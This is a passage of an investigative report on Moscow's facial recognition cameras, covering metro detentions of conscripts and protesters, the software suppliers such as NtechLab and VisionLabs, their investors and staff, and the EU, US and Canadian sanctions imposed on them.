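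The first large group of metro cases came in May 2024, when the authorities held more than 50 conscripts at an assembly point on Ugreshskaya Street. Oksana Parshina, the mother of one of them, said that officials had declared the young men wanted as draft evaders and that police had then stopped them in the metro, in cafes and near universities. Pavlova (2024) doesn't mention facial recognition in *Hunting season*, but her report suggests that by then the police had a list of wanted conscripts, which they would need for an automated search.

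The most detailed account involving the cameras is from 11 November 2024. Alexander, a 19-year-old who had skipped his summons and was contesting his fitness category in court, told The Insider (*The unwilling were tasered or had their papers signed for them*) that two policemen asked for his documents at Mendeleevskaya station. One looked at his passport and said, "Yep, it's him." At the station's police room, officers told him the facial recognition system had flagged him. The policeman's remark suggests that the two were waiting for a particular person, which makes this case stronger than most from 2022. In the same article, a 25-year-old says police caught him at an ordinary document check outside Arbat station.

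A bank worker told AFP that he had avoided the metro for weeks because of the cameras, until heavy traffic forced him to take it one evening in late 2024. Two officers entered his carriage at the next station, and within three days he was in a military unit, according to Kyiv Post's version of the report. Police stopped protesters similarly quickly in 2022, but he doesn't say that the officers mentioned a camera.

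Reports of metro detentions continued in 2025, but groups that help conscripts disagreed about the cause. In *Camera shy*, published by Novaya Gazeta Europe that spring, a staff member of Get Lost, which helps men avoid the army, said the group didn't know "whether the cameras really pick out people who have ignored their summons". A lawyer from another group said that changes to the law in 2023 had allowed police to track conscripts through CCTV, phone bills and other records.

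In October 2025 Oleg Filatchev, head of the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, said in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* that enlistment offices flag men who contest their draft in court in government databases as if they were draft dodgers, and the cameras then pick them out. Police had just detained one of the group's clients, aged 19, in the metro. He said by phone that around 20 others at the assembly point had been caught the same way, according to The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders*. Both articles rely on the Civil Alliance for this case, so they don't confirm each other. The Insider also lists detentions that Get Lost had recorded at other stations.

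The latest reports, from October 2026, mostly describe document checks. The Moscow Times' Russian-language *Raids on conscripts for "express dispatch" to the army begin in Moscow* (2026) reports that police in the metro were stopping young men, checking their passports and making them unlock their phones and open the state services app. National Guard officers in the city also have tablets that show a man's military status from his passport details, the lawyer Artyom Klyga said in The Moscow Times' Russian-language *Russian security forces begin receiving tablets with access to the military register* (2026). An officer with one of these tablets can identify a man the army wants during any passport check. Radio Svoboda's *Seized in the metro and taken away* reports that rights groups counted about 50 detentions they considered unlawful in Moscow and St Petersburg in October, but this figure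 includes detentions outside homes and in public offices.

The cases since 2023 make the reports from 2022 more believable, because they show that Moscow's authorities were willing to use cameras to find men for the army, but they don't prove that those reports are true. Conscription and mobilization apply to different men on different legal grounds, so a list of 19-year-olds who missed a summons in 2024 doesn't show whether police had a list of reservists in 2022. The authorities also had much more time to organise the search for conscripts, since mobilization in Moscow lasted less than four weeks. Loktev's statement about the cameras came six months after mobilization ended.

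## Contracts, company statements and sanctions on the suppliers

Officers often told detainees that Sfera had flagged them, but detainees cannot know whose software Sfera runs on. NtechLab is the supplier named most often in reports on the Moscow cameras. Its software was almost certainly running in the city camera network in 2022, but it is much less clear whether the metro was still using it when police stopped opponents of the war there.

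### Four algorithms in the city network

In August 2022 BBC Russian found four contracts that Elektronnaya Moskva, a company under the mayor's office, had recently published. They went to a single supplier without competition and covered technical support and maintenance of the city's video analytics. The contracts were worth nearly 800 million roubles (about $13.4 million) over two years, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system*.

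The contracts name four facial recognition products: NtechLab's FindFace, VisionLabs' Luna Platform, Tevian's FaceSDK, and Kipod from the Belarusian company Synesis. Masri found the same four names in 2022 contracts on the state tender website, but these were probably the same documents, so this is likely one piece of evidence. It is still good evidence that the city used the products, since a city has little reason to pay for the upkeep of software it doesn't use.

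A representative of Moscow's IT department had mentioned VisionLabs and Tevian by January 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network*, although Novaya Gazeta Europe writes that NtechLab was the only known supplier before the contracts became public. Biometric Update's account fits the BBC's finding that the system began with three algorithms and that the city added Kipod later. The EU and Britain sanctioned Kipod's maker, Synesis, in December 2020, saying that the authorities in Belarus used Kipod to track and repress pro-democracy activists. Synesis called the accusation "absurd".

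The IT department said that all four algorithms process every camera stream at the same time and that a "special formula" combines their results. ICT.Moscow describes the same design, with the four algorithms connected to one detector, and gives higher accuracy as the reason. Each algorithm therefore makes its own code for a face and its own similarity score.

The city has not published the formula, but a hypothetical example shows why it is hard to credit a match to one company. Suppose the system averages the four algorithms' scores and reports a match at 0.72 or above. If they score a passer-by at 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.75 and the system reports a match. Removing the first algorithm would lower the average to 0.70 and prevent the match, but removing any one of the other three would not. If all four had scored 0.90, removing any one would not have changed the result.

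Blaming a particular company for a particular match would therefore require the four separate scores and the formula for combining them. The 77.87% in the police papers on Dmitry Ivanov could be one algorithm's score or a combined result. If the department described the system correctly, the city network used software from both NtechLab and its competitors in every comparison.

The IT department, which answered questions about the contracts, doesn't run Sfera, so the contracts may not explain the metro detentions on Russia Day. Novaya Gazeta Europe's article gives the impression that they do by ending with the detentions.

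### Whose software ran in the metro

The public evidence on the metro consists mainly of four statements, all of which Masri reported.

| Source of the statement | Date | Software in the metro |
|---|---|---|
| City of Moscow, news release | 2021 | Algorithms from Tevian, NtechLab and VisionLabs |
| Transport department, news release | December 2022 | VisionLabs technology in Sfera |
| Anton Nazarkin, VisionLabs executive | By March 2023 | VisionLabs in Face Pay; he knew of no other use in the metro |
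| NtechLab spokesperson | By March 2023 | No NtechLab technology "as of 2022" |

Tevian did not reply to Masri, and she could not determine which products other than VisionLabs' were part of Sfera.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Masri does not say whether the three companies in the 2021 release supplied the security cameras, Face Pay or both. Nazarkin said VisionLabs sells to Moscow through a third party he declined to name, so the transport department could have been using the company's algorithm in Sfera without his knowledge. The department had no obvious reason to name the wrong supplier, while VisionLabs, headquartered in the Netherlands, had good reason to distance itself from political arrests. VisionLabs is therefore the most likely supplier of Sfera's face matching at the end of 2022, though the department's release doesn't rule out others.

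Synesis may have been one of them. Its Kipod system also works at Moscow metro stations, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab considering Asia HQ in Thailand*. Novaya Gazeta Europe mentions a page on Synesis's website about the company's work for the metro. Neither article makes clear whether Kipod was matching faces at the gates.

The phrase "as of 2022" in NtechLab's statement could mean from the beginning of the year or by some point during it. Most of the known stops took place between 9 May and 30 September. NtechLab's software could have flagged all of those people if the metro stopped using it in November, but none of them if the metro stopped in January. The transport department's release came in December and fits either reading.

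NtechLab gave no exact date and had an obvious interest in denying involvement. It cited a non-disclosure agreement and made no similar denial about the rest of the city. That does little to make its denial about the metro more credible, because the contracts were already public. By saying "no longer", NtechLab in effect admitted that the metro had used its software before, which agrees with the 2021 release. The software may therefore have been running in the metro when police detained Vladimir Zalishchak and Georgy Malets there in early 2021.

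Two later statements do not necessarily contradict the company. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) quotes Kremlin minutes from August 2023 in which Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, told Putin that "every camera has this NtechLab facial recognition system". He was promoting a company that Rostec presents as its own, and speaking about Russian cities in general. In September 2022 an NtechLab manager told a transport conference in Moscow that the Federal Security Service had certified FindFace for use at transport facilities. So NtechLab was still looking for transport customers that autumn, but they may not have included the metro.

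The company may also have contributed indirectly to the stops if police used the city camera network to identify people at rallies and then put them on Sfera's watchlist. Zalishchak believes this happened to him. He told journalists that cameras had already recognised him at the January 2021 rally. For 2022 there is no comparable account of how people got on the list, and police often didn't need cameras to identify people to add. They had already arrested Luba Krutenko twice at protests and knew Sergei Pinchuk from his demonstration outside the Kremlin.

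NtechLab was a supplier of Moscow's facial recognition in 2022, but nobody has shown that its software flagged anyone in the metro that year.

### NtechLab, its investors and its staff

Alexander Kabakov and Artem Kukharenko founded NtechLab in 2015. Its first well-known product, released in February 2016, was FindFace, an app that matched a photograph of a stranger to a profile on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. About 500,000 people reportedly downloaded it within two months. In a video promoting the app, Kukharenko says it would be interesting to make an algorithm that works well with CCTV cameras. The company later sold recognition software to Moscow's IT department and to shopping malls, which could use it to catch shoplifters.

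State-linked Rostec then became a part-owner of NtechLab in 2018, and in 2020 NtechLab announced a $15 million investment from a Russian state fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Carlson and colleagues found eight shareholders in the Cypriot company that owns NtechLab. One is a firm owned by Alexander Nazarov, who ran Rostec's investment arm until December 2022, and another ultimately belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. People familiar with NtechLab's discussions said that in 2021 its leaders talked about moving abroad and the investors resisted.

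NtechLab's defence of its work has changed little. Alexander Minin, its chief executive in January 2020, said the system helped police catch terrorists and pickpockets, and that "the software itself doesn't break any laws or do any harm". The company has since said that it complies with local laws and has no access to its customers' data or video. The lack of access is plausible, because the city stores the footage and police supply the images of wanted people, so NtechLab probably didn't choose whom to put on a watchlist. But if it can't see how customers use the software, it can't give any assurance that they aren't using it against protesters.

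Some NtechLab staff were uneasy well before the invasion. As arrests of activists mounted, the ethics of the technology came up repeatedly at company meetings, according to people familiar with the meetings, who said employees had resisted its use at rallies and refused to sell it to the military. But Rostec had announced in April 2019 that the armed forces and special forces would use NtechLab's facial recognition. Both accounts could be true if Rostec promised something that NtechLab's staff then refused to provide. NtechLab's leadership concluded that the technology did good overall, even if police sometimes used it to arrest a dissenter.

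Former NtechLab employees who spoke in early 2023 judged their work differently. One said most people at the company had seen the software catch real criminals and believed it saved lives, and he still thought it had. Another said they shouldn't have built it, though Russia had seemed a completely different country in 2017 and 2018. A third compared facial recognition to a knife, which can cut food or people, and regretted the company's role in Moscow's system. These few accounts don't establish what software the metro was using in 2022.

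NtechLab's founders can't settle the question either. Kabakov left Russia in December 2021, and Kukharenko left in February 2022 after stepping down from the company. Both declared their opposition to the war on social media. Kukharenko told Carlson and colleagues that he and Kabakov had given up their shares and cut all ties with NtechLab, and that the company forbade its employees to communicate with them after their anti-war statement.

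NtechLab kept doing business with the state. In June 2022, Artem Zinnatullin, a software engineer in the United States, published a list of its employees. He said he did so after the company sold the Moscow government a new product that recognises people by their silhouettes. Some of those on the list reported online harassment. Leaked budget documents analysed by Carlson and colleagues show that the presidential administration later planned to buy an NtechLab licence for more than 80 million roubles a year. The licence was for a project to analyse video from across Russia, partly to check people for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". The documents do not establish that the purchase was completed.

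### American chips, tests and prizes

At least three of the four companies in the city's contracts had used American chips. Masri found that NtechLab and VisionLabs had used Nvidia graphics processors, which speed up neural network training and image matching. Synesis had used Intel processors to run Kipod. There was no suggestion that either chipmaker had breached sanctions. Nvidia said its brief work with the two Russian companies had ended before February 2022, and both chipmakers said they stopped shipments to Russia after the invasion.

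Their products kept arriving through other sellers. Customs records list at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products between April and October 2022, and at least 57 of them contained graphics processors. Nvidia said it would stop doing business with any customer it found to have broken US export law. Masri did not trace any of these chips to Moscow's cameras.

All four suppliers had also taken part in facial recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which said that participation doesn't mean it approves of a company's business. NtechLab won $25,000 in 2017 and $15,000 in 2019 in contests run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency. The agency said it holds the contests to follow the market and has no role in what companies develop afterwards. The prizes show that NtechLab's algorithm performed well, but they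 aren't evidence that the agency helped Moscow use it. They were also small compared with the $15 million that investors put into the company in 2020.

### The EU sanctions of July 2023

The EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab and Tevian on 20 July 2023. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) added 12 people and five organisations to the EU's human rights sanctions list. Nine of the people were listed over Alexei Navalny's treatment in prison or the attempted assassination of the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza. The other three are Oleg Baranov, the head of the Moscow police; Eduard Lysenko, the head of the city's IT department; and Natalia Sergunina, the deputy mayor responsible for that department. The organisations are the Moscow police, the IT department, NtechLab, Tevian and Elektronnaya Moskva, which had organised tenders for the facial recognition software.

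The Council gave almost identical reasons for sanctioning NtechLab and Tevian. It said that both had cooperated with the IT department to develop Moscow's facial recognition system, and that the police received the system's data and used the system "as a tool of repression". It therefore held each company responsible for "providing technical or material support for serious human rights violations in Russia".

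This supports what the contracts show about the city camera network, but the regulation does not mention the metro or Sfera. The Council did not list the transport department or VisionLabs, the only company the department had named as Sfera's supplier. It also gave no dates for NtechLab's cooperation with the city.

The regulation is also a finding by governments that no court tested before it took effect, and it cites no cases, numbers or sources. The Council found that police had used the system to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and activists who took part in peaceful protests for Navalny, against corruption and against the invasion. Much other evidence supports this, including the judgment in *Glukhin* earlier that month. In its public explanation, the Council went further and wrote of "mass arbitrary arrests", as quoted in Gessant's *EU sanctions 18 individuals and five entities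 responsible for human rights violations*.

The Council stated that police had used facial recognition to track down and detain "draftees seeking to evade mobilisation". This claim is far more definite than the public evidence. It appears in all eight entries that concern facial recognition, but the repetition is not additional evidence. The Council may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have relied on the same press reports from October 2022.

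### Gig workers and the sanctions since 2023

NtechLab and Tevian used gig workers abroad to help train their software. In March 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* traced tasks for both companies to Toloka, a platform that belonged to the Dutch arm of the Russian technology company Yandex. Some tasks called for photographs of the workers' own faces. One, which offered $0.50 for five pictures, was aimed at people of African, Latin American or Asian heritage, probably because facial recognition tends to perform worse on faces that are rare in its training data. In other tasks, workers drew boxes around human bodies or watched short clips and identified what a person was doing.

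The workers included people in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They could often see which company had ordered a task but learned little about its purpose. The Bureau did not establish which versions of the software used their work, so the work can't be linked to a particular camera system in Moscow.

Some of the work may have continued after the EU sanctions, which prohibit people and companies in the EU from providing services to those listed. Two recordings of an NtechLab task appeared on YouTube in September 2023, and one briefly shows news headlines from 4 September. A worker posted a screenshot of a Tevian task in December 2023, but the image could have been older. Toloka replied that both companies had their contracts with its Russian subsidiary, that the amount of work was "immaterial" and that none of its EU, Swiss or US entities had served them or taken their money. Yandex's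 Russian arm confirmed that it was still working with NtechLab in March 2024.

In December 2024 the United States put both companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government has "reasonable cause to believe" are acting against US interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) gives as the reason that they supply facial recognition software to the Russian government, which uses it to "track and target peaceful protesters and activists". It doesn't mention men sought for the army. Exporters now need a licence to send either company anything covered by US export rules, including American chips, and the bureau will normally refuse one. The listing does not freeze the companies' assets.

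The EU listings freeze assets. On 1 December 2026, the Council of the EU extended the sanctions regime for five years and kept every listing under it in force until 8 December 2027, according to its *Human Rights* (2026). The regime now covers 152 people and 49 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends its global human rights sanctions until 2031* (2026).

Canada has also sanctioned NtechLab, according to Base's *Ntechlab* (2026), a compilation of official lists from April 2026 that mistakenly files the Canadian entry under Australia. Base found no match for the company on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, where a listing would freeze its US assets, and shows no British listing. The compilation may have missed an entry, and the United States or Britain could have sanctioned NtechLab since April.
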